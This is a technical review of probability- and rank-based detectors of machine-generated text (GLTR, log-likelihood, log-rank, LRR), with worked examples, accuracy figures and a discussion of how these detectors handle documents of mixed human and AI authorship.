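# Log-likelihood, GLTR and log-rank detectors of machine-generated text, and their accuracy on text of mixed authorship

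## What these detectors measure, and what counts as mixed text

A detector of machine-generated text estimates whether a language model wrote a passage. One family of detectors runs the passage through its own language model and checks how well that model predicted each word. Machine prose tends to be easier to predict than human prose, so a long run of well-predicted words counts as evidence that a machine wrote it. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) presents an early tool built on this idea, which colours each word by its rank in the model's list of predictions. Researchers have mostly tested such detectors on documents with a single author. But people now routinely draft, extend and polish text with AI tools, and it is less clear what a detector's score refers to when a document has two authors.

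### Probability, rank and entropy

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually contains tens of thousands, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Software generates text by picking one token from this distribution, appending it and repeating the process. To analyse existing text, the software instead looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next.

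After the words "The cat slept on the", a model with a vocabulary of only five tokens might give "sofa" a probability of 1/2, "mat" 1/4, "floor" 1/8, and "roof" and "piano" 1/16 each. If the author wrote "floor", that token's probability is 1/8 and its rank is 3, where rank 1 is the most probable token. Detectors usually work with the logarithm of the probability, because a text's total probability is a product of many small numbers and logarithms turn the product into a sum. In base 2, the log-probability of "floor" is −3.

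The third reading is the entropy of the prediction, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Chen and Liu (2023), in *STADEE*, compute it over the whole vocabulary $V$ at each position:

$$H = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

The entropy for the five tokens above is 1.875 bits. It does not depend on which token actually follows, so it would be the same if the next word were "piano". Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of choices, here about 3.7.

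Perplexity applies the same conversion to the tokens that actually occurred. It is the exponential of their average negative log-probability. Two tokens with probabilities 1/2 and 1/8 have an average base-2 log-probability of −2, so their perplexity is 2² = 4. On average, they were as hard to predict as a draw from four equally likely options.

### Why generated text consists of likely tokens

The main reason is how software picks tokens. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) generated text with GPT-2 Large. The text looped through repeated phrases when they searched for the most probable continuation, and was incoherent when they sampled from the full distribution. They attributed the incoherence to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of candidate tokens, each improbable but with too high a combined probability.

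Generators therefore tend to pick tokens from the head of the distribution, the few most probable tokens. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards them. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Nucleus or top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the toy example, top-k with k = 2 leaves "sofa" and "mat", while top-p with p = 0.8 also leaves "floor". Both rules exclude "piano", but human writers have no such cut-off and could still choose it.

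Alignment tuning, the additional training that turns a raw model into an assistant, narrows the choice of next token further. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the effective number of next-token choices in Llama models before and after tuning. Tuning cut the number by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and at the start of an answer sometimes from about 12 to 1.2. With so few choices, there is little chance of sampling an unlikely token. The number also tended to fall as a text went on, but unexpected context could raise it again, which may matter where human sentences interrupt generated ones.

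Whether machine text is more predictable than human text depends on the sampling settings. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) compared 2,000 human texts with counterparts that Llama-3.2-3B wrote under 37 settings. The human texts had an average perplexity of 14.32. The machine texts averaged 4.10 at temperature 0.7 and 10.41 with top-p at 0.9, but 38.08 at temperature 1.0 with no truncation, so plain sampling made them less predictable than the human texts. These averages vary erratically (top-k gives 16.04 at k = 50 but 9.63 at the looser k = 75), probably because a few unusual texts skew them. However, Holtzman and colleagues had already found the same reversal with GPT-2. Both results come from base models, and the tuning effect suggests that the reversal would be weaker in an assistant.

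### Scoring models and kinds of detector

The generating model is the one that wrote the text, and the scoring model computes the probabilities the detector uses. They are usually different, because whoever runs the detector rarely knows which model wrote the text or has access to its probabilities. The scoring model will then assign low probabilities to some tokens that the generating model ranked highly. It also lacks the prompt, and Gehrmann and colleagues warned that text conditioned on a hidden prompt could have a different distribution.

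The signal remains despite at least some of this mismatch. Luo, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection*, scored human texts and Llama-2-13B continuations with an unrelated model, GPT-J-6B. They counted how often a token fell outside the set of most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Tokens in the human texts fell outside this set more often in news, stories and explanatory answers, though the gap was smaller in news.

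Detectors differ in how much they learn from examples. A zero-shot detector uses an existing language model to compute a score, such as the average log-probability of the tokens, and flags the text if the score crosses a threshold. It needs no training, but someone must choose the threshold, normally using texts of known origin. A feature-based detector feeds token probabilities or ranks into a small classifier, such as logistic regression, which learns from labelled texts how to weigh them. A fully trained detector takes the text itself as input and is a whole language model, often RoBERTa, fine-tuned on labelled human and machine texts.

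Fully trained detectors are highly accurate on text like their training data but can fail badly on other text. Dubois and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a mixture of all their settings and got at least 95% accuracy on each one. When they replaced the human news articles in the test with articles from another source, average accuracy fell to 72%. Chen and Liu argue that fine-tuned detectors rely on particular phrases in the training data, and that probabilities and ranks work better on new text because they discard the wording.

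### How to read the accuracy figures

PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025* (2025), the web page of a detection competition, gives the raw counts for a simple trained baseline. The baseline flagged 66 of 1,277 human texts as machine-generated and passed the other 1,211. It flagged 2,285 of 2,312 machine texts and missed the other 27.

The false positive rate is the fraction of human texts that a detector wrongly flags, here 66 out of 1,277, or 5.2%. The detection rate, also called recall, is the fraction of machine texts that it flags, here 98.8%. Precision is the fraction of flags that are correct, here 2,285 out of 2,351, or 97.2%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.98.

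A useless detector can get a high F1. One entry in the same competition flagged every human text in the final test as machine-generated and still got an F1 of 0.906, slightly above the baseline's 0.904. F1 doesn't count correctly identified human texts, and it rises when machine texts make up most of the test, as they did there.

AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random machine text scores as more machine-like than a random human text. If two human texts score 1 and 3 and two machine texts score 2 and 4, the machine text scores higher in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value near 0 means that the detector almost always scores the human text as more machine-like. Dubois and colleagues found that Binoculars, a zero-shot detector that compares the predictions of two models, had an AUROC of 0.99 on text sampled at temperature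 0.7 but 0.02 at temperature 1.1.

A detector can also have a high AUROC and still be unusable. Suppose that 10 of 100 human texts score above every machine text and the other 90 score below every machine text. The AUROC is 0.90, but a threshold strict enough to flag only five human texts catches no machine text. Formulaic human prose can cause this kind of problem. In the same competition, most systems gave an excerpt from the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 some likelihood of being machine-written. It therefore helps to fix the false positive rate first and report the detection rate at that point. If a threshold that flags 5 of 100 human texts also flags 70 of 100 machine texts, the detection rate is 70% at a 5% false positive rate. *DETree* (2025), a study of jointly written text, reports this figure alongside AUROC.

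### Four kinds of mixed text

Mixed text is text with wording from both a human and a language model. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition whose second part required entrants to sort documents into six categories. Four of these are kinds of mixed text. The other two are fully human text and machine text that a machine then disguised, possibly without any human involvement.

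In the simplest kind of mixed text, a human writes the opening and a model continues it. Such a text has one change point, the position where the writer changes from human to model.

A document may also have generated spans scattered through human text, with any number of change points. Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025), in *LLMTrace*, made such documents by masking random sentences in human texts and having models fill the gaps. CoAuthor, an older collection of 1,447 writing sessions, was produced more naturally, by writers who could ask GPT-3 for a suggestion and then accept, reject or edit it. If nobody edits the generated sentences, a reader who knew the history of either kind of document could mark which parts were generated.

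Marking which words came from a human and which from a model is less useful when the model polishes or rewrites human text. Suppose a student writes "The results was different then we expected" and a model returns "The results differed from our expectations." The model keeps only the first two words, but the claim is the student's. *Decoupling Content and Expression* (2025) separates polishing, which adjusts words and sentences, from restructuring, which reorganises the content to improve its logical flow.

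In the reverse case, a human edits generated text. Eighteen professional writers did this for LAMP, a collection of about a thousand generated paragraphs, mostly literary fiction. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites an experiment by Baumler and colleagues in which 81 participants edited generated text. Their edits moved the texts about half a standard deviation towards each writer's own style, but the texts remained closer to the model's writing than to what the same person wrote unaided.

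Polishing and editing can both leave a sentence with two authors, and such sentences are harder to detect. Luo and colleagues scored individual CoAuthor sentences by log-likelihood and got an AUROC of 0.80 for telling human sentences from generated ones, but only 0.65 for telling human sentences from jointly written ones.

*LLM-as-a-Coauthor* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) defines mixed text more narrowly, as human text that a model has revised or machine text that a human has revised, and treats continuation as one type of machine revision. *D2C-Routing* (2026) labels content and expression separately, so human text polished by a model has human content and machine expression, while a generated essay reworded by a student has machine content and human expression. Detectors based on token probabilities measure the wording and do not directly measure whose ideas a text contains.

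### Is any of it generated, how much, and which parts?

People want to know different things about a mixed document. A publisher that bans generated text wants to know whether the document contains any. *Measuring Human Involvement in AI-Generated Text* (2025) uses the hypothetical example of an examiner who wants to know the percentage of human involvement and which words the candidate supplied.

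Identifying which parts of a document are generated is more demanding than detecting whether any are or estimating their share, because an exact answer also provides the other two. Tolstykh and colleagues label each document with the start and end positions of its generated spans. A fully human text has no spans, and a fully generated one has a single span covering the whole text. The generated share is the total length of the spans divided by the length of the document. The share alone doesn't show where the generated text is, since 30% could be one long closing passage or sentences scattered throughout.

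A document-level score does not show even what share of a text was generated. An intermediate average log-probability could come from formulaic human prose, a document that is one-third generated, or a fully generated text sampled at a high temperature.

In *MixDetect*, Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) separate the scope of editing in polished text, which is the proportion of words affected, from its intensity, which is how much those words changed on average. They multiply the two to get the overall magnitude, so light changes (intensity 0.2) to 80% of the words and heavy changes (intensity 0.8) to 20% of them both give 0.16. To train their detector, they align each edited text with its original and label every word as kept, substituted or inserted. Deleted words get no label because they don't appear in the edited text.

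The choice of question also determines which answers are correct. Zhang and colleagues counted mixed text as machine text in some tests and as a third class in others, so a verdict of "machine" on a polished email would be correct only in the first kind of test. Finer categories are also much harder to get right. The system that won the human-or-machine task in the 2025 competition with an F1 of 0.989 also won the six-way task, but with an F1 of 0.65. Some of that drop comes from having six categories to confuse instead of two.

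## GLTR: colouring words by their rank

Gehrmann and colleagues built GLTR, the Giant Language model Test Room, to help people without technical training judge whether a model wrote a text. The user pastes in a passage, and GLTR colours each word by its rank in a scoring model's predictions but leaves the verdict to the user. Because it marks individual words, GLTR is an obvious tool to try on mixed text, where a single score for the whole document is hard to interpret.

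### Three tests and two overlays

At each position, GLTR computes the probability of the word that appears, its rank, and the entropy of the scoring model's prediction. The probability and rank test whether the words are among the model's most probable predictions, where most generators pick theirs. The entropy tests whether the preceding text is so familiar to the model that its next prediction is concentrated on a few words.

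The public version offered two scoring models. GPT-2 117M, the smallest GPT-2, predicts each word only from the words before it. BERT was trained to fill in blanks, so GLTR masks each word in turn and gives BERT about 30 words of context on either side. In a mixed document, BERT's predictions for the last human words before a change point would therefore depend partly on the generated words after it.

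By default, the main overlay colours a word green if it ranks in the top 10, yellow in the top 100, red in the top 1,000, and purple beyond that. Users can change these thresholds. A second overlay shows the probability of the actual word divided by that of the top prediction. In the earlier example, "floor" had a probability of 1/8 and "sofa" had 1/2, so the ratio is 1/4. Three histograms above the text show the number of words of each colour, the distribution of these ratios and the distribution of the entropies.

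The best-known demonstration uses a story about unicorns in the Andes, which the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 wrote from a human prompt. GLTR scored the story with a much smaller version of GPT-2, but the generated part still had no purple words and very few red ones. A New York Times article and a scientific abstract had far more of both.

### Accuracy on single-author text

For a more systematic test, Gehrmann and colleagues took 50 articles from each of six sources, three machine-generated and three human. Two of the generated sources were GPT-2 1.5B, one sampled at temperature 0.7 and the other limited to the top 40 predictions. The third was Heliograf, the Washington Post's automated system for reporting local sports results and governors' races. The human texts came from children's books, the New York Times, and abstracts in *Nature* and *Science*.

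The GLTR paper trained logistic regression classifiers on two human and two generated sources, tested them on the remaining source of each kind, and repeated this for every combination. One classifier used only a document's average word probability, and another used the share of the document's words in each of four rank buckets. The baseline classifier used a bag of words, which records how often each word occurs and ignores word order.

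| Feature | AUROC with GPT-2 | AUROC with BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.71 ± 0.25 | 0.70 ± 0.27 |
| Four rank buckets | 0.87 ± 0.07 | 0.85 ± 0.09 |
| Bag of words (no scoring model) | 0.63 ± 0.11 | 0.63 ± 0.11 |

The average probability had an AUROC of 0.71 ± 0.25, which ranges from slightly worse than chance to nearly perfect, so it must have worked well on some pairs of sources and badly on others. The buckets were more accurate and more consistent. Gehrmann and colleagues did not report an AUROC for entropy, the third test.

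In the trained bucket classifier, unlikely words counted as evidence of human writing. An odds ratio above 1 favours a human author, and the ratio was 5.32 for a word outside the top 100 predictions and 0.09 for a word that was the top prediction. Words outside the top 100 were 2.41 times as frequent in human texts as in generated ones under GPT-2's rankings, and 1.67 times as frequent under BERT's.

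The 0.87 shouldn't be read as GLTR's accuracy on documents in general. A third of the generated articles came from Heliograf, so the figure doesn't measure the detection of GPT-2 alone. The test also labelled every document as either human or generated, so it provides no evidence about text of mixed authorship.

The choice of human texts may also have raised GLTR's reported accuracy. Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, repeated the bucket test on 192-token excerpts and got AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.56. Their human texts came from the same kind of web pages as GPT-2's training data, whereas GLTR's came from genres that GPT-2 was not imitating. They suggest that this difference explains the gap. If so, the original classifier had partly learned to separate genres.

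However, the AUROC of 0.52 that Ippolito and colleagues report for text generated with top-k sampling at k = 40 is puzzling. The generator could never pick a word outside its top 40, and they scored the text with the same model, so almost none of the generated words should have landed in the bucket for ranks above 100, where human words regularly land. The buckets should have separated the two kinds of text easily, so something else in the set-up may have lowered the score.

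### When unlikely words were a sign of a machine

Gehrmann and colleagues also plotted rank against entropy for New York Times articles and GPT-2 text. The human writers used unlikely words more often than GPT-2 did, even where entropy was low.

Eleven years earlier, the same pattern had been a sign of machine text. Lavergne, Urvoy and Yvon (2008), in *Detecting Fake Content with Relative Entropy Scoring*, wanted to catch web spam, including networks of thousands of generated pages. Much of this text came from n-gram models, which predict a word from only the last few words. Lavergne and colleagues computed each text's perplexity under their own n-gram model and flagged those with high perplexity. For 5,000-word texts based on Wikipedia, a detector that looked at three-word sequences had an F1 of 0.90 when the generator used two-word sequences, but only 0.21 when the generator also used three-word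 sequences.

Their second method penalised an unlikely word where the next word was easy to predict. "Bed and" is nearly always followed by "breakfast", so they considered "bed and the" a strong sign of forgery. In GLTR, such an unlikely word would be evidence of a human author.

Gehrmann and colleagues attribute the reversal to better language models. In a statement from Harvard's engineering school, Strobelt said that people could once recognise machine text by its mistakes, but now recognise it by its highly probable and "somewhat boring" words. The sampling method probably matters too, since Dubois and colleagues found that plain sampling made even Llama-3.2-3B's text less predictable than human text.

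The 2008 experiments also included an early form of mixed text, human writing with spam keywords inserted by a program. On 5,000-word Wikipedia texts, the perplexity detector's F1 rose from 0.71 when keywords made up 10% of the text to 0.91 when they made up 50%. These keywords stood out because they were improbable, whereas modern models tend to insert probable words, which are already common in human writing.

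### The study with students

Thirty-five students in a university course on language processing volunteered to test the overlay. They judged five texts without it, had a short tutorial, and then judged five more with it, under a 90-second limit. Each set of five had two GPT-2 texts, one Heliograf report and two New York Times excerpts. Accuracy rose from 54.2% without the overlay to 72.3% with it.

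The students' first-round accuracy was worse than it looks, because three of the five texts were generated and a student who called every text fake would have scored 60%. The students trusted 56% of the texts in that round, and they trusted Heliograf's reports (68.6%) more often than GPT-2's texts (51.4%).

It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the colours. Gehrmann and colleagues assigned texts to the two rounds at random, which rules out an easier second set as the main explanation. But all the students used the overlay only in the second round, after the tutorial, so practice or the tutorial could account for some of the gain. The paper also gives only overall accuracy for the second round, so it is unclear how often the overlay led students to reject a genuine article.

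The students also noticed that the unicorn story kept repeating the name Pérez and never used "he", and that Heliograf's sentences had very similar structures. These patterns are unrelated to probability, so the overlay may have helped partly by making people read more closely.

The 72.3% figure also applies to text from 2019. Ippolito and colleagues already doubted that colour-coding would keep working as generators improved, and results from some recent models support that doubt. Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote the Book?*, had ten recent models write whole books. GPT-5.1's books had an average perplexity of 31.67, close to the 31.36 of human books, so a GPT-5.1 chapter would probably show about as much red and purple as a human one. Other models' books were more predictable, with Claude Sonnet's averaging 18.89. The prompts included excerpts from human books as examples,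 which may have made the prose less predictable than these models' usual output.

### Bucket counts as a feature-based detector

An automatic detector based on the overlay counts the words in each bucket and divides each count by the total number of words. A 200-word passage with 140 green, 36 yellow, 16 red and 8 purple words gives the numbers 0.70, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.04. The logistic regression multiplies each number by its learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that a machine wrote the passage.

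Sources differ on the original buckets. Gehrmann and colleagues say they match the four highlight colours, and Chen and Liu give the same boundaries. Ippolito and colleagues list rank 1, ranks 2 to 5, ranks 6 to 100, and ranks above 100. The published odds ratios are for the top prediction and for words outside the top 100, which fits Ippolito and colleagues' list better.

Ippolito and colleagues also tried 50 buckets, which Chen and Liu cite as an improvement. AUROC rose only on top-k text, from 0.52 to 0.76, and stayed at about 0.55 on nucleus-sampled and untruncated text. One likely reason is that each bucket covered 1,000 ranks, so the first one combined all the words GLTR colours green, yellow or red. The 50 buckets were finer only among very unlikely words, which are rare.

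Shetty and colleagues instead grouped ranks into 50 buckets, each holding an equal share of the probability, and counted how often a word from one bucket follows a word from another. When identifying which of the ten models had written a book, these transitions got an F1 of 0.78 with plenty of training books, compared with 0.30 for GLTR's buckets. This comparison did not separate the effect of finer buckets from that of transitions. The rank version was also poor at recognising that a human book came from none of the ten models (0.11), while a version based on entropy transitions did this perfectly.

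Chen and Liu had pointed out that counting words discards their order, and the transitions address this weakness. Their detector, STADEE, keeps each token's readings in sequence. They report an F1 of 87.05% on Chinese text, 9.28% higher than GLTR's. STADEE also uses more kinds of readings than GLTR, so order may not explain the whole difference.

Bucket counts discard the order of the words, which is especially a problem for mixed text. Suppose that 80% of the words in a generated passage are green, against 60% in a human passage of the same length. Placing one passage after the other gives a document that is 70% green, and so does alternating their sentences. The two documents have the same bucket counts, but the overlay shows how they differ.

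In *OpenTuringBench*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2025) tested GLTR on news articles wholly or partly written by seven open models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Its F1 was 0.980 on fully generated articles, 0.657 on human articles that a model had continued, and 0.467 on human articles that a model had revised. GLTR missed more than two-thirds of the revised articles. But F1 also fell to 0.511 on fully generated articles when the sampling temperature was 1.0.

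### Reading the colours in a mixed document

The overlay shows where the unlikely words are. If a student wrote the first half of an essay and a model wrote the rest, a reader might see fewer red and purple words in the second half. But GLTR has no rule for deciding whether such a change is real, and many apparent changes are due to chance.

Suppose that words are independent and that 12% of a human's words and 5% of a model's fall outside the top 100, a ratio close to the measured 2.41. About 8% of 20-word human sentences would then have no red or purple words, and about 8% of generated sentences of that length would have three or more. In a 30-sentence essay written entirely by a human, about two sentences would look generated.

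Subject matter also affects the colours. In their online introduction to the tool, Strobelt and Gehrmann observe that the most informative parts of a text almost always appear in red or purple. In a Heliograf report, nearly everything was green or yellow except the names of players and teams. A red patch in a mixed document may therefore be a list of names, while a human may have written a green passage such as a routine opening sentence. Strobelt and Gehrmann add that the reader needs a strong command of the language to judge whether an uncommon word makes sense in context.

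A hidden prompt, or seed, can make the colours misleading even if the same model wrote and scored the text. Gehrmann and colleagues warned about such seeds. In their informal checks the effect faded fairly quickly, but they called for a proper evaluation.

Having the prompt can make a large difference to detection by rank. Taguchi, Gu and Sakurai (2024), in *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text*, had Llama 2 7B Chat summarise news articles and scored the summaries with GPT-2 XL. Average rank had an AUROC of 0.432, slightly worse than chance, when the detector was given only the text. It rose to 0.977 when the detector was also given the prompt, which included the article. This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because only the generated texts came with a prompt, and almost any summary is easier to predict given the article. Someone checking a document rarely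 has the prompt, so 0.432 is closer to the accuracy they would get.

The kind of mixed text determines how much of the seed is hidden. When a model continues a human opening, the opening stays in the document and the scoring model processes it before the generated part, although any separate instructions remain hidden. A draft that a model polishes is also part of the seed, but the reader usually has only the finished version.

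## Log-likelihood, log-rank and their ratio

GLTR's user decides whether a text is machine-generated, but a zero-shot detector needs a single score for the whole text. The simplest score is the average of one of GLTR's measurements over all the tokens. The common scores differ in which measurement they average and whether they take its logarithm first.

A five-token example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose that a scoring model gives the tokens of passage A these readings:

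| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 60 |

Passage B is identical except for its last token, which has a probability of 0.20 and a rank of 2. With natural logarithms, the two passages score as follows:

| Score | Passage A | Passage B | Machine text tends to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-likelihood | −2.05 | −1.45 | higher |
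| Mean rank | 14.4 | 2.8 | lower |
| Mean log-rank | 1.37 | 0.69 | lower |
| LRR | 1.49 | 2.09 | higher |

B, the more predictable passage, looks more machine-like on every score. However, the one-token change divides the mean rank by five but only halves the mean log-rank.

### Mean log-likelihood

The log-likelihood score of a text with $t$ tokens is

$$L = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p_i$$

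where $p_i$ is the probability that the scoring model gives token $i$ after reading the tokens before it. The log-probabilities in passage A are −0.51, −1.20, −3.00, −0.92 and −4.61. They add up to −10.23, which gives a mean of −2.05. Reversing the sign gives the log-perplexity. The corresponding perplexities are about 7.7 for A and 4.3 for B. All three put texts in the same order of predictability, so they have the same AUROC.

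The log-likelihood score dates back to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the staged release of GPT-2. Its detector computed the total probability of a text and flagged the text if the total crossed a threshold. The detector was 83–85% accurate on text GPT-2 generated with top-k sampling, which was worse than the report's baseline built on counts of short word sequences.

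A total is flawed because it depends on length. Two copies of passage A's readings would add up to −20.46, although the tokens are no harder to predict. Later detectors therefore divide the total by the number of tokens.

GLTR's classifier had already used an average, but of the probabilities rather than their logarithms. In the example, the mean probability is 0.27 for A and 0.31 for B. The difference is small even though the last token is 20 times as likely in B, because 0.01 and 0.20 are both small beside 0.60. The logarithm of that token's probability rises by 3.0, and unlikely tokens can affect the average logarithm far more than likely ones can. Unlikely words also best separated human from generated text in GLTR's tests, which may be why its average-probability classifier was so inconsistent.

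### Mean rank and log-rank

The mean rank is the average of the tokens' ranks. Four of the five tokens in passage A rank 8th or better, but the mean is 14.4 because the last token contributes 60 of the total of 72. If that token had ranked 6,000th, the mean would be about 1,202.

A single rare word can distort the mean rank even in a longer text. Suppose 499 tokens of a 500-token text have an average rank of 10. If the remaining token is a misspelling or an unusual surname with rank 30,000, the mean rises to about 70, and a generated text could then look human.

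The log-rank score takes the logarithm of each rank before averaging:

$$R_{\log} = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log r_i$$

With the logarithm, changing the last rank in passage A from 60 to 6,000 raises the score only from 1.37 to 2.29, and the word at rank 30,000 adds about 0.02 to the average of the 500-token text. Going from rank 1 to rank 10 raises the score as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. This suits a language model's predictions, because ranks of 20,000 and 30,000 both show little more than that the model gave the word a low probability.

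The logarithm therefore has opposite effects on the two readings. It magnifies differences between small probabilities and shrinks differences between large ranks.

Gehrmann and colleagues had proposed rank as a test but sorted the ranks into buckets, which also limits the influence of a single rare word. The log-rank score comes from *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which used it as a baseline for a more elaborate method. That method makes many slightly reworded copies of a passage and measures how far their log-probability falls below the original's, a drop that tends to be larger for generated text. In the paper's tests, log-rank separated human from machine text better than log-likelihood or mean rank did.

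In *Luminol-AIDetect*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) give more recent evidence for taking the logarithm of the rank. They tested the scores on RAID, a benchmark with eight kinds of text and eleven generating models, by training a logistic regression on each score alone, which amounts to learning a threshold. Mean rank wrongly flagged 20.8% of the human texts and missed 12.4% of the machine texts. With log-rank, these error rates were 4.6% and 4.7%.

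### The log-likelihood log-rank ratio

Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *DetectLLM*, combined the two logarithmic scores by dividing one by the other:

$$\text{LRR} = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log r_i}$$

The ratio is 10.23 / 6.87 = 1.49 for passage A and 7.24 / 3.47 = 2.09 for passage B. The base of the logarithm cancels out.

Both the numerator and the denominator are smaller for predictable text, so machine text has a higher ratio only if the denominator shrinks by a larger proportion. In the example, replacing the last token cuts the numerator by 29% and the denominator by 50%. Su and colleagues suggest a similar plausible reason for the higher ratio, which is that log-rank distinguishes machine text more clearly than log-likelihood does.

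They also describe the two parts as complementary. Probability measures how confident the model was in a token, and rank measures how the token compared with the alternatives. Suppose the first token of passage A remained the top prediction but had a probability of only 0.20, because many different words could have followed. The log-likelihood score would fall from −2.05 to −2.27, which suggests a human author. The log-rank score would not change, and LRR would rise from 1.49 to 1.65, which suggests a machine. Under LRR, a text therefore looks more machine-written when the writer picks the model's top-ranked word in a context where many others would fit.

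The ratio has a lower limit of 1. If a token has rank $r$, at least $r$ tokens, including itself, are at least as probable as it is, and their probabilities add up to at most 1. Its probability $p$ is therefore at most $1/r$, so $-\log p$ is at least $\log r$. The ratio has no upper limit. If every token is the model's top prediction, all the log-ranks are zero and the ratio is undefined. A short, highly predictable passage can come close to this, and its LRR then depends heavily on one or two tokens.

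For their first tests, Su and colleagues used seven models with between 1.5 and 20 billion parameters. They gave each model the first 30 tokens of a human text to continue, and compared 300 generated texts with the 300 human originals. The model that generated a text also scored it, which is the easiest case for this kind of detector. The average AUROCs across the seven models were:

| Score | News | Wikipedia | Stories |
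|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-likelihood | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Mean rank | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Mean log-rank | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Mean entropy | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| LRR | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

LRR had its largest lead on Wikipedia paragraphs, where it also beat DetectGPT's 0.85. On Wikipedia-style text from Llama-13B, the newest of the seven models, log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.43 and LRR had 0.69. LRR degraded less, but 0.69 is weak for a detector with access to the generating model.

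These results are for a sampling temperature of 1. At 0.5, log-likelihood, log-rank and LRR all had AUROCs of about 0.99. Mean rank still had an AUROC of only 0.78, probably because a few rare words continued to dominate it. With top-p sampling at 0.96, log-rank did very slightly better than LRR on news and stories.

Su and colleagues estimate that LRR takes twice as long to compute as log-likelihood or log-rank, though the extra time seems avoidable because one pass through the scoring model gives both the probabilities and the ranks. Methods that rely on reworded copies of the text are far slower. Su and colleagues also introduced one of these, NPR, which divides the average log-rank of the copies by that of the original. NPR had higher AUROCs than LRR on news and stories, but took at least 50 times as long as log-likelihood or log-rank.

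LRR's advantage has not held in every later test. On RAID, La Cava and Tagarelli found that it flagged slightly fewer human texts than log-rank (4.3% against 4.6%) but missed more machine texts (8.4% against 4.7%). Their scoring model was GPT-Neo 2.7B, which had not generated the texts.

### Entropy points both ways

Another simple score is the mean entropy of the scoring model's predictions. Gehrmann and colleagues expected generated text to have low entropy, but Mitchell and colleagues found the opposite and treated high entropy as a sign that a machine wrote the text.

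Su and colleagues followed that convention, and their results suggest that neither direction is reliable. The AUROC was slightly above 0.5 on news and Wikipedia but 0.39 on stories, where low entropy would have been the better sign of machine text. Temperature had an even larger effect, with an AUROC of 0.52 at a temperature of 1 and 0.26 at 0.5. Treating low entropy as the sign of machine text would have given 0.74 at the lower temperature.

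A detector with a threshold fixed in advance can do worse than guessing if it assumes the wrong direction. In *AGENT-X*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) set thresholds on Wikipedia paragraphs and their GPT-Neo counterparts, then applied them to news, stories and biomedical answers from ChatGPT. The entropy detector was right 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, probably because GPT-Neo's text had higher entropy than human text and ChatGPT's had lower. Log-likelihood was right 83% of the time in the same test.

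### Conflicting credits and reversed signs

Papers credit the same score to different sources. *C-ReD* (Qing, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of detectors on Chinese text, credits log-likelihood to Solaiman and colleagues, log-rank to Mitchell and colleagues, and LRR to Su and colleagues, which matches the original papers. Li and colleagues credit log-likelihood to GLTR and log-rank to Solaiman and colleagues in their main text, but credit both to GLTR in their appendix. *Who Wrote This?* (2024) also credits log-rank to GLTR.

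GLTR is an understandable candidate, since the averages build on its tests of individual words. But "GLTR" in a results table may refer to the bucket classifier or to one of these averages, and the two can perform very differently. The abbreviations also vary. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (Quaremba, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses "LLR" for LRR, but "LLR" usually stands for the log-likelihood ratio, a different statistic.

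The direction of the rank scores causes more serious confusion. A word in first place has a high rank in everyday English but a low rank number. Gehrmann and colleagues describe green and yellow words, the most predictable ones, as having high rank, but later write that human text "uses high-rank words more frequently", meaning words with large rank numbers.

Other papers state the rule itself backwards. The main text of *DetectLLM* states that a passage is more likely to be machine-generated if its average rank or log-rank is higher, while the appendix correctly associates smaller values with machine-generated text. *DetectRL* (2024), a widely used benchmark, makes the same error for log-rank, and the appendix of *AGENT-X* repeats it in the same wording. In the example, the backwards rule would make passage A, with its rare word, the more machine-like of the two.

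The slip in *DetectLLM* must have been only in the wording. Reversing the direction of a score turns an AUROC of 0.72 into 0.28, and the published AUROCs for rank are all above 0.5 except one for Llama-13B, which is just below.

The results of Quaremba and colleagues look more like a real sign error. They correctly state that machine-generated text tends to have smaller ranks, but their AUROC for mean rank is below 0.4 on 10 of 16 test sets. On English social media posts it is 0.214, while log-likelihood has 0.790. Reversing the rank score would give 0.786, so they probably computed the AUROC as if larger ranks indicated a machine. If so, their table understates mean rank, which works about as well as log-likelihood on these posts.

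### What all these scores depend on

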